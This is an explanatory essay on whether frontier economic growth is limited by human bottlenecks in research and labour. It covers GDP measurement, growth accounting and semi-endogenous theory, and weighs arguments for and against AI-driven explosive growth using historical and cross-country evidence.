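# Is economic growth near a ceiling set by human bottlenecks, and what would lift it?

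## What a ceiling on growth would mean

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years. Economists disagree about why the pace has been so steady and whether it could be much faster. One explanation is that growth depends on people, whose number and abilities grow slowly. People do the research that yields new methods, and all the work that machines cannot do. If this explanation is right, a rich economy has a growth ceiling, the fastest rate it can sustain given its scarcest inputs. A human bottleneck is a step in production or research that needs people and so limits the whole process, however abundant everything else becomes. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question a practical one, because companies may eventually mass-produce machines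 that do what only people do now.

### Measuring growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period. The flour a baker buys isn't counted separately, because the price of the bread already includes it. Nominal, or current-dollar, GDP uses the prices of the day, so it rises when prices do, even if output doesn't. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, and "growth" nearly always means growth in real GDP.

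The latest official US figures, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), show output growing at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in current dollars from July to September 2026. Rising prices accounted for nearly two points of that, so real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent. An annual rate is the growth that four such quarters in a row would produce, so real output rose about 1.1 percent during the quarter.

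Stating growth that way magnifies every fluctuation. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts quarterly rates that include 0.1 percent at the start of 2025, 4 percent in the next quarter and 0.2 percent at the end of the year. The bureau's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4 percent, almost a percentage point below its second estimate. A ceiling would limit the growth an economy can sustain for years, so one strong quarter is very weak evidence about it. In 2025 as a whole, the US economy grew by 2.1 percent, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026).

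GDP per person, which is output divided by population, is a better guide than total GDP to living standards and the pace of new methods, because a country can raise total output by having more people. Total growth is roughly growth per person plus population growth. US GDP grew 2.1 percent in 2025 and the population is growing by about half a percent a year, so growth per person was a little over 1.5 percent. For advanced economies as a group, the IMF put 2025 growth at 1.9 percent in total and 1.6 percent per person. For emerging and developing economies, where population grows faster, it put growth at 4.4 percent in total and 3.4 percent per person.

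In October the IMF updated its figures for world economic growth to 3.5 percent for 2025 and a forecast of 3.1 percent for 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). These are also totals. World population grows by a little under 1 percent a year, so output per person rose by roughly 2.5 percent in 2025. The October forecast for the United States is 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, according to *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%* (耿 and 刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

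A world growth rate also depends on how statisticians weight countries. The IMF's headline figure values output at purchasing power parity, which counts a haircut in Delhi at roughly the price of the same haircut in Denver. This gives poorer, faster-growing countries more weight than market exchange rates do. In April the IMF put 2025 world growth at 3.4 percent using purchasing power parity and 2.9 percent using market exchange rates.

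Rich and poor countries grow in different ways. The most advanced economies must find new ideas to grow, which is called frontier growth. A claim that growth is near its ceiling is about this kind of growth. Poorer economies can also grow by adopting methods already in use elsewhere. This catch-up growth can be much faster because others have already done the inventing, but it slows as the gap with rich countries closes. China's growth, for example, averaged 8.3 percent a year from 2008 to 2017 and was 5.0 percent in 2025, and the IMF projects 3.3 percent for 2031.

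### Levels and rates

Growth compounds, so small differences in the annual rate become large differences in income over time. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) recommend first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then converting the answer into an annual growth rate. Becoming twice as rich sounds like a lot, but it takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent.

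| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |

A slow start raises the growth rate needed later. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five of the 15 years, doubling by the end requires 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten.

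It also matters whether a change raises the level of output once or raises the growth rate permanently. Suppose a new technology makes an economy 10 percent more productive and takes ten years to spread. Growth is about one percentage point higher during those ten years, then returns to its earlier rate. The economy stays richer, but the ceiling on its growth rate is unchanged.

Explosive growth, at the far end of the scale, means world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, define it more precisely as world output in some year exceeding 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak as the baseline excludes recoveries like Macao's, whose economy grew by 75.3 percent in 2023, on the IMF's figures, but was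 still about a fifth smaller than in 2019, before the pandemic closed its casinos. The definition also covers the whole world because a single small country can grow this fast on a windfall. Guyana's output more than quintupled between 2019 and 2024 as its offshore oil fields opened, but it relied on foreign buyers, equipment and skills.

### Capital, labour and ideas

Economists often summarise production in one line:

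Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is real output. K is capital, the machines, buildings, computers and other equipment that people have made to produce things. L is labour, the work that people do. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Output equals productivity times capital raised to the power α, times labour raised to the power one minus α. The exponent α (alpha) measures how strongly output responds to capital, and 0.3 is a common value. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same split, but they make α the exponent on labour and set it to 0.7.

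Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but with α at 0.3, doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 percent. The next doubling requires twice as many new machines and adds another 23 percent. Giving workers ten times as much equipment, with nothing else changed, would only double output. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. It is the simplest form of the human bottleneck, because each added machine leaves fewer workers per machine.

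The same formula implies that output growth is approximately TFP growth, plus 0.3 times capital growth, plus 0.7 times labour growth. If capital grows by 3 percent, labour by 0.5 percent and output by 2.25 percent, the inputs account for 1.25 points and TFP growth for the remaining 1 point. TFP growth is therefore a residual, the part of output growth that added inputs do not explain. Better technology raises it, and so do measurement errors, better management and fewer barriers to trade.

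New ideas are the main reason to expect TFP to keep rising. Economists call ideas nonrival because everyone can use the same idea at once. Two factories need two sets of machines and two workforces, but any number of factories can share one design without wearing it out. Copying every factory and worker therefore doubles output even if ideas stay the same, so an economy that doubles its inputs and also improves its ideas more than doubles its output. Erdil and Besiroglu base their main argument for explosive growth on these increasing returns.

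Labour has kept returns of this kind from producing runaway growth. A country that produces more can invest more in capital such as machines, which help it produce more again. Higher output does not expand the human workforce in the same way. Any additional children take about two decades to become adults, and in rich countries higher incomes have gone along with smaller families. Schooling raises what each worker can do, but a person can spend only so many years in school. AI systems and robots that could do human work would remove this limit, since investment could multiply them as it multiplies machines. In the formula, K and L would then grow together and diminishing returns would disappear. Moll and Imas accept this reasoning in theory, although they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

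How far such machines would help depends on how well they replace people. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Suppose a cook can fry in butter or oil. If butter becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to oil, and the cook then uses 20 percent less butter for each spoonful of oil, σ is 2. A delivery firm can hardly replace drivers with vans, because a van without a driver delivers nothing. If drivers' wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of vans, the firm will keep almost the same number of vans per driver, so σ is close to zero.

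If σ is above one, an economy can make do without either input if it has enough of the other. If σ is below one, both inputs are essential, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed moves output towards a limit that it never passes. The production function above has a σ of one, so more machinery always raises output, though ever more slowly. Ten times as many machines double output, and a hundred times as many quadruple it. Whether the true σ for machines and people is above or below one is among the things economists most need to know about a world with capable AI.

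### Four kinds of ceiling

"Growth is near its ceiling" can mean at least four things, because the limit could come from ideas, unautomated tasks, the speed of building, or physics. The remedies differ. If several limits apply to the same economy, the lowest one sets the growth rate, and lifting it raises growth only as far as the next. Steady growth of 2 percent doesn't prove that there is a ceiling. An economy that could grow much faster might grow at that rate because it invests little or regulates badly.

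On the first view, new ideas arrive about as fast as people can find them. In semi-endogenous growth theory, ideas get harder to find, so a steady flow of them takes an ever larger research effort, and long-run growth depends on how fast that effort grows. Since researchers are people, population growth ultimately sets the pace. Erdil and Besiroglu infer that the fastest long-run growth should be of the same order as the fastest population growth, about 3 percent a year, and find that this matches the historical record. A research workforce that expanded for decades while productivity grew no faster would be evidence for an ideas limit. A rise in total factor productivity growth that lasted ten years or more, with no increase in the number of researchers, would be evidence against it. If AI did the extra research, that would show that people had been the constraint and that machines had removed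 it. A burst of discoveries alone would not show that the limit had lifted, because a discovery has to change what firms produce before it enters GDP.

Another possibility is that ideas are plentiful but tasks only people can do hold output down. Economists call such tasks weak links when other tasks cannot make up for them. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs that are hard to automate and "relational goods", where the buyer wants to deal with a person. If such tasks set the limit, then as machines make other things cheap, a growing share of spending should go to work that people still do, its relative price should rise, and total growth should stay much as it was. Rapid growth in total output while people still did those tasks, with customers content to buy other things instead, would be evidence against this limit. If the tasks themselves were automated and growth then took off, the limit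 would have been real, but the economy would have escaped it.

The limit may instead lie in how quickly an economy can build and reorganise. Power stations, chip factories and housing take years to finish, and firms are slow to change how they work. Evidence for this limit would be a proven and profitable method that spreads slowly even where money and workers are available. Catch-up growth already provides some evidence against it. Ethiopia's economy grew by an average of 10.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2017, according to the IMF, somewhat faster than China's. Poor countries start with little capital and have growing workforces, so the comparison with a rich country is loose. Still, construction speed seems unlikely to be what holds frontier growth to 2 percent, since other economies have grown several times as fast. It is much less certain that building could keep up with 30 percent growth.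 Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years in adding AI workers reduce growth only slightly in their model, but they also count land, energy and capital among the inputs that might expand too slowly.

A slow rollout and a shortage of human labour could both leave GDP little changed despite impressive machines, but prices help to distinguish them. If unautomated tasks are the constraint, pay should rise for the people who do them. Chips, grid connections and construction should have high prices and long waiting lists if the constraint is building.

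Physics limits an economy's growth rate only indirectly, by capping its size. Output that grows by 2 percent a year for a thousand years ends up about 400 million times larger. If every unit of output needs some minimum of energy or material, no positive growth rate can last forever. We can infer little from this about the next few decades unless the economy is already close to the limit. It would appear close if energy use per unit of output had stopped falling and no investment could enlarge the energy supply. Large untapped sources of energy, or output that kept rising on a flat energy supply, would suggest that the limit is not close. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who appeal to physical limits seldom work out how much growth those limits would allow. An energy shortage is not in itself evidence that the economy is near a physical limit. For example, 耿 and 刘 report that the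 IMF expects wartime disruption to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz to take up to 0.9 percentage points off world growth in 2026, before other supplies make up part of the loss.

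## The historical record of growth rates

An economy's growth ceiling must be at least as high as any rate it has already sustained, so past growth sets a minimum for estimates of that ceiling. For economies at the technological frontier, the minimum is about 2 percent a year. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, shows that steady growth of 2 percent a year closely fits 150 years of US output per person, despite a steep fall in the Great Depression and a rebound around the Second World War. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, finds a less regular trend in England and Western Europe. He puts US growth at 1.8 percent a year between 1870 and 2016, enough to multiply income per person about fourteenfold.

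This steadiness is surprising because technology changed so much. Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, and within fifty years electricity had transformed factories and cities. The past 150 years also brought the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor, the personal computer and the internet. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that none of these seems to have changed the long-run growth rate of the US economy. A desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet income per person kept growing at about the same rate.

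Inventions may have failed to raise growth above 2 percent because it was limited by slow growth in research effort or by the many tasks people still had to do. Alternatively, each new invention may only have kept growth from slowing. The blog Conversable Economist (2026), whose author edits the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that keeping growth at 2 percent may have taken the whole extraordinary run of innovations. Jones raises the same possibility. If so, AI might be the latest invention to postpone a slowdown.

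In an early draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give some evidence that the inventions were necessary. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while capital, labour and other productivity grew as they actually did, there would have been almost no growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023. The calculation cannot show whether a faster supply of inventions would have raised growth above 2 percent.

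Both readings may be right. If ideas get harder to find, growth would have slowed without the inventions, and it was still limited by how fast research effort grew. Jones attributes most US growth since the 1950s to changes that cannot go on forever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of effort going into research.

It is still odd that inventions arrived at just the rate that kept growth steady. Slow adoption probably explains part of this. Jones thinks that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, so the gains from different inventions overlapped. Davidson doubts that the steadiness will last. In many theories, growth stays constant only if some parameter takes one exact value, and any deviation makes growth speed up without limit or fade to nothing. This makes him more inclined to think that the past 150 years are a transition between other patterns.

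### Ten thousand years of growth

Over longer periods, growth has sped up. In the data Davidson uses, world output first grew faster than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3 percent around 1400, and faster than 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500. The rates are for total output, so they include population growth.

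Davidson argues that while food was scarce, higher output could feed a larger population, which found more ideas, and those ideas raised output further. Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable today, and in earlier times labour was too. Because both grew with output, the increasing returns from sharing ideas kept speeding up growth.

A simple version of this account makes growth depend on the size of the economy:

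g = s Y^B

Here g is the growth rate of world output, Y is that output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is one, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Doublings that take 100 years, 50 years, 25 years and so on add up to 200 years, so the formula gives infinite output at a definite date. The same is true of any B above zero. David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated B at about 0.55 from world output since 10,000 BCE, and his curve reaches infinity in 2047.

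Nobody takes the infinity literally. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman recalls that in 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and jokingly forecast an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026.

Actual growth has fallen well below such curves, and Davidson gives the demographic transition as a reason. From about 1880, parents in the richer countries had fewer children as incomes rose. Higher output no longer led to more workers, which ended the feedback that had accelerated growth, and growth per person in the most advanced economies has been roughly constant since about 1900. A rival explanation is that research began to yield less for the same effort. Davidson thinks smaller families mattered more, because in the models he examined growth would have continued to accelerate if population had kept rising with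 output. He infers that AI able to replace workers could restart the acceleration.

Some of the best evidence that larger populations invent more is a comparison that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. About 10,000 years ago, Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island were isolated from one another and had populations of very different sizes. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by starting population. Chance alone would produce that match one time in 120. But Davidson points out that Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals for farming than Australia, so population may not explain the whole difference.

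The data are the weakest part of the case. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also found very little sign in archaeological datasets that growth had risen in step with the size of the economy. In his view, a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

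Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 do look too noisy to use, but that discarding them removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. He argued that a model with separate steady rates for foraging, farming and industrial societies fits those later centuries badly, even though it has more adjustable parameters.

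Davidson concedes that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. He also found that Roodman's model still gives better than even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if the data start in 1300, but not if they start in 1600. The forecast therefore depends on estimates of late medieval output, which are poor. Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's study, calls the fit with accelerating growth "reasonable (though ambiguous)" in his Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, which seems about right.

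Economic growth has clearly sped up over the long run. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, Benjamin Jones repeats an argument for this by the economist Lant Pritchett that does not rely on ancient data. US income per person is now about 100 times the minimum that keeps people alive. At 2 percent annual growth, income multiplies by 100 in about 230 years, so growth cannot have averaged 2 percent for longer than that.

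Jones objects to using this acceleration as a precedent for a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 percent. Early growth rates are close to zero and poorly known, which makes the ratio of later to earlier growth almost meaningless. The past increase was tenfold if growth started at 0.3 percent, a hundredfold if it started at 0.03 percent, and infinite if it started at zero. In percentage points, the increase was about three in each case, and world growth has never risen by anything like 30 points.

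Davidson accepts that the ratio is sensitive and says he now relies on it less. But he replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3 percent growth, and would have been wrong. The history is a good reason not to rule out 30 percent growth, but a poor guide to how likely it is.

### A possible peak around 1960

Magnus Vinding, in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, doubts that growth will accelerate again and has argued that the growth rate may already have peaked, around 1960. He measures history in doublings of the world economy instead of years. By his estimates, world output was growing by around 6 percent a year in the mid-1960s and by an average of 2.65 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, about three doublings later. He argues that three doublings had always brought faster growth before, apart from brief fluctuations, but this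 time the growth rate fell by about half.

Davidson's own comparison of slowdowns gives this argument some support. World output grew by about 70 percent between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, and not at all between 1200 and 1400, before acceleration resumed. From 1970 to 2020, the world economy became 5.4 times as large without growth accelerating. Davidson takes this contrast as weak evidence that the recent slowdown has a systematic cause. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century lags far behind the long-run trend.

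In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding points to a pattern in the errors of Roodman's model. Growth from 1600 to 1970 was nearly always towards the top of the model's predicted range, while growth since 1980 has been towards the bottom and has generally slipped further. The figures for 1990 to 2019 fall between the 20th and 30th percentiles, so each is only mildly improbable by itself, but a long run of errors in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance.

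World growth can fall from a peak without the frontier having reached a ceiling. About one percentage point of the fall since the 1960s comes from population growth, which has slowed from about 2 percent a year to about 1 percent. Much of the rest probably reflects the end of postwar catch-up. *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth After World War II* (Fogel 2005) describes a "Golden Age" in which rich countries grew at twice their long-term average, after many economists had expected stagnation. Western Europe and Japan were rebuilding and adopting American methods, which they could do only once. World output per person grew by 2.07 percent a year from 1950 to 2024, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). That average is close to the long-run US rate, but it combines frontier growth with catch-up.

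Vinding's figures also fit Davidson's account quite well. If growth accelerated because more output led to more people, it should have stopped accelerating once that was no longer true. Vinding and Davidson disagree about what would happen if machines could do people's work. Vinding thinks growth has many bottlenecks besides human ability and expects current trends to roughly continue. Past growth rates cannot settle this disagreement, because no past economy had such machines.

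### The fastest episodes

Some economies have grown several times as fast as 2 percent a year, for very different reasons.

| Economy and period | Growth in total output per year | Time to double at that rate | What expanded quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1979–2023 | 8.9% | 8 years | Industry using methods from abroad |
| South Korea, 1961–1990 | over 9% | under 8 years | Industry using methods from abroad |
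| United States, 1941–1943 | 17–19% | about 4 years | War production, with idle workers |
| Guyana, 2019–2024 | about 40% | about 2 years | Offshore oil |

China's economy grew by an average of 8.9 percent a year from 1979 to 2023, according to its National Bureau of Statistics. China Services Info's *China ranks first in driving world economic growth from 1979 to 2023*, which reports that figure, gives 3 percent for the world over the same years. Growth of 8.9 percent a year for 45 years multiplies output more than 45 times. Population growth contributed only about one percentage point of China's annual rate. Even if the official figures are a point or two too high, China's growth was far faster than any that frontier economies have sustained.

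The World Bank attributes China's growth to investment and export manufacturing, an approach it thinks has largely reached its limits. China could buy machinery and learn production methods that already worked in other countries, and millions of workers moved from farms to factories, where each produced more. As the gap with the richest economies narrowed, growth slowed to 5.0 percent by 2025.

South Korea has gone further through the same process. According to its national accounts, its economy grew by an average of more than 9 percent a year from 1961 to 1990, and population growth contributed a little under two points of that. Companies there learned to make steel, ships, cars and electronics with technology from Japan and the United States. The country is now rich, and its growth has fallen to around 2 percent or less. It still invests heavily and builds chip factories and ships as well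 as anyone, so it is unlikely to have slowed because it lost the ability to build. Its firms have fewer proven methods left to copy, though growth in total output is also slower because the workforce has almost stopped growing.

The United States during the Second World War is the only example here of a leading economy growing so quickly. Official US accounts show real output rising 17 to 19 percent in each year from 1941 to 1943, or almost two-thirds in total. Car makers switched to aircraft, tanks and engines. The government bought the output, so firms did not have to find customers.

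Much of this growth came from hiring people who had been out of work. Unemployment fell from about one in seven American workers in 1940 to just over one in a hundred in 1944. Growth slowed to about 8 percent in 1944, and output shrank by more than a tenth in 1946 as war orders ended. The exact rates are doubtful because of price controls and the difficulty of valuing bombers. The war still shows that a rich economy can reorganise its factories within a few years when it is clear what to make and there are spare workers. The pace could not have lasted, because few unemployed workers were left to hire.

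Guyana's oil boom is the fastest of the four but the least informative, because the country has fewer than a million people and this kind of growth lasts only while new fields are opening.

### From copied methods to new ones

The growth of China and South Korea is evidence that the speed of building does not hold frontier growth to 2 percent. Both started with worse roads, weaker banks and less experienced managers than the rich countries, yet both grew more than four times as fast for decades. New capital earned high returns because they had so little of it, and they had workers ready to leave farming. Most importantly, they had many proven methods still to adopt, which the richest economies lack. A shortage of new ideas is therefore the more likely limit at the frontier.

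The comparison helps much less in separating a shortage of ideas from a shortage of workers for tasks that machines cannot do. Many of the methods China copied were ways to automate work. When a task still needs a person in the richest economies, it is often because nobody has found a good way to automate it. In those cases, the missing idea and the unautomated task have the same effect on growth.

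Countries can also grow slowly even when the technology they need already exists. Benjamin Jones notes that most of the world's people live in countries where consumption is between a fifth and a twentieth of the frontier level, or even a hundredth, because those countries have not managed to use existing technology. He thinks governance is often the obstacle. China and South Korea are unusual successes, so their growth is closer to the best case for catch-up than to what a typical country should expect.

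A country developing new technology faces difficulties that a country copying existing technology can avoid. South Korean shipbuilders could hire foreign engineers and see working shipyards before they built their own. The owners of the first factories to use electric motors had no such examples and had to discover which layouts worked. A rich economy also has more to replace. Jones gives the example of air travel, which needed airports, supply chains and new skills, and left little work for stables and coach drivers. Growth of 30 percent a year would require changes larger than the shift to air travel every few years. Airlines and pilots would have good reason to resist whatever made them obsolete, and governments struggle to manage such conflicts even at present growth rates.

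Davidson replies that large gains need not require unfamiliar infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million in goods and services a year, while average world output per person is around $10,000. If AI let everyone consume that much, output per person would rise a hundredfold, and doing this in 18 years would take growth of about 30 percent a year. Advice, teaching and entertainment could plausibly expand that fast because they need little construction, but large houses and private aircraft would require an enormous increase in building.

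No large economy has sustained growth much above 10 percent a year, even when adopting methods that already worked elsewhere. Davidson argues that 30 percent is only three times as fast, and that one country willing to remove the obstacles would be enough to start the process. He thinks the chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth is less than half, but says he spent very little time on the question.

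## What growth accounting says about people and ideas

Growth accounting divides an economy's growth among its sources. The basic version leaves TFP growth as an unexplained remainder. Semi-endogenous growth theory attributes most of that remainder to growth in the number of people looking for new ideas. Applied to the United States, the theory implies that growth of 2 percent a year is well above the rate the economy can sustain. The ceiling, which in this theory comes from ideas, could be as low as 0.3 percent.

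### How growth depends on the number of researchers

The theory starts from an equation for the production of ideas:

Ȧ = R^λ A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make each worker, and Ȧ ("A dot") is the amount added to it each year. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If it is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the output of new ideas, because some researchers make the same discoveries. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries help researchers, as microscopes helped biologists, and negative if each discovery makes the remaining ones harder to find.

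Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g_A = Ȧ / A = R^λ / A^(1−φ)

This rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, g_R. The bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of ideas. Setting these equal gives the main result:

g_A = [λ / (1−φ)] × g_R

Suppose λ is 1 and φ is −2, so the ratio in brackets is one third. If research effort grows by 3 percent a year, ideas grow by 1 percent. By the time productivity has doubled, research effort will have grown eightfold. If the number of researchers stopped growing, they would still find new ideas, but the growth rate would gradually fall towards zero.

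Research effort can grow faster than the population while the share of people working in research is rising. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. The growth ceiling is therefore the ratio in brackets times population growth. The population that matters is that of all the countries producing new ideas, because ideas cross borders and a country like Singapore can use discoveries made elsewhere.

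Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, considers whether making researchers more skilled could substitute for adding more of them. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years more than doubles their productivity. But the gain stops once every researcher has had twenty years of education. For skills to grow without end, the children of parents with twice the education would have to learn twice as much in each hour of school, and Jones sees essentially no evidence that they do.

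### Where the 2 percent came from

Fernald and Jones (2014) estimated the ratio in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, using US data for 1950 to 2007. Research effort in the advanced economies grew by 4.2 percent a year, and the growth they credit to ideas was 1.61 percent a year, which gives a ratio of 0.38. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, this implies a φ of about −1.6, so past discoveries have made new ones considerably harder. Output per hour grew by about 2 percent a year, of which 1.2 points came from the rising share of workers in research, 0.4 from better-educated workers and only 0.4 from population growth.

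Jones later made a similar calculation for output per person, this time allowing for better use of people's talents.

| Source of US growth since the 1950s | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| More schooling | 0.5 | People can spend only so many years in school |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | The gain ends once people are in the jobs that suit them best |
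| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| More capital per unit of output | 0.0 | Capital has grown only as fast as output |
| Population growth | 0.3 | It lasts only while the population grows |
| Total | 2.0 | |

Capital contributes nothing in Jones's accounting. Americans acquired far more machines and buildings, but only in step with output, and Jones credits that investment to the ideas and skills that made it possible. Talent, research and population together account for 1.3 points. This would be about 0.9 points of TFP growth in the usual accounting, which gives capital its own share.

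Some of these numbers are much firmer than others. Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and economists have good evidence that an extra year raises earnings by 5 to 7 percent. Jones says the figure for talent, which comes from a study of declining discrimination against women and Black Americans, is very uncertain. The split between research and population depends on an assumed ratio. Jones sets it at one third and labour force growth at 1 percent a year, which gives population growth 0.33 points and leaves about 0.67 for the rising share of people in research.

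Once the limited sources run out, population growth of 1 percent a year would support growth in living standards of only 0.3 percent a year. Studies of large migrations suggest a higher ceiling for the same population growth, from 0.7 to 1.3 percent, which is still below today's pace. But Jones suspects that these estimates partly reflect activity moving from one region to another.

If Jones is right, the ceiling on US growth could be below 2 percent, even though the economy has long grown at that rate. An economy can grow faster than its sustainable rate for generations while schooling and research expand, but not indefinitely.

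The limited sources show signs of weakening. Americans born in the 1970s received almost 14 years of schooling, twice as much as those born in the 1880s, but later cohorts have received no more. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, the number of researchers grew by 4.1 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8 percent from 2003 to 2018. If that slowdown of about a third is permanent, the theory implies that long-run growth will also be about a third slower. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but it is unclear how much of China's research in those years extended the frontier rather than catching up to it.

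Growth accounting doesn't show when the limited sources will stop contributing, though Jones thinks they could continue for another 50 or even 100 years. Fernald and Jones add that φ may change. Ideas could become easier to find beyond some point, run out, or come in waves after inventions such as electricity.

### Measuring the productivity of research

The claim that ideas are getting harder to find rests largely on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020). They define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. If it takes twice as many researchers to keep crop yields growing at 2 percent a year, research productivity has halved.

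"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of men with college degrees. The result is roughly the number of researchers that the money could hire. Without this step, a pay rise for scientists would look like an increase in research.

| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold |
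| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold |
| Cotton yields, including pest control | 1969–2009 | Up 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | Up 9-fold | Down 5-fold |
| Sales of 469 listed firms | Three decades | Up 3.8-fold | Down 9-fold |

For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so keeping growth steady has required doubling research effort every 13 years. Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the increase in effort, since TFP growth fell by a little less than half.

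Computer chips are the best-known case. According to Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, and found that each doubling takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Counting those firms' research more narrowly or more broadly gives figures from 8 to 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, because Intel did less than half a percent of the industry's research in 1971.

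Relative to the progress made, though, ideas have become harder to find at a slower rate in chips than in any other field. Research effort on chips grew by about 7 percent a year and chip density by 35 percent, so each percentage point of growth in research came with 5 points of progress. In the whole economy, it came with about a third of a point. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because firms expanded research so fast, and they did so because better chips were so valuable. If the rest of the economy resembled the chip industry, even slow growth in the number of researchers could support rapid economic growth.

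Progress can also become easier for a time. Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. For breast cancer, each published clinical trial was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but less than one year by 2006.

### Objections and later tests

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea about chips raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. For life expectancy, Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea saves a fixed number of years of life, so they do not measure ideas the same way in every case.

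The objection is a fair criticism of the title, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be more accurate. The objection matters less for the growth ceiling, which is a limit on percentage growth.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Official statistics omit much of it, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm, and they probably omitted more in the past, when fewer inventors worked in corporate laboratories. But true research effort could have stayed constant since the 1930s only if the statistics omitted about 95 percent of it then and none of it now. Better measurement could make the increase much smaller without eliminating it.

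*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) argues that research drew in less talented people as it expanded, and attributes a substantial part of the fall in research productivity to the resulting decline in average ability. If so, that decline would stop once research stopped growing relative to the workforce. The permanent part of the fall in research productivity would then be smaller than it looks, and the growth ceiling would be higher. Bloom and colleagues think their method already allows for this, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to research spending.

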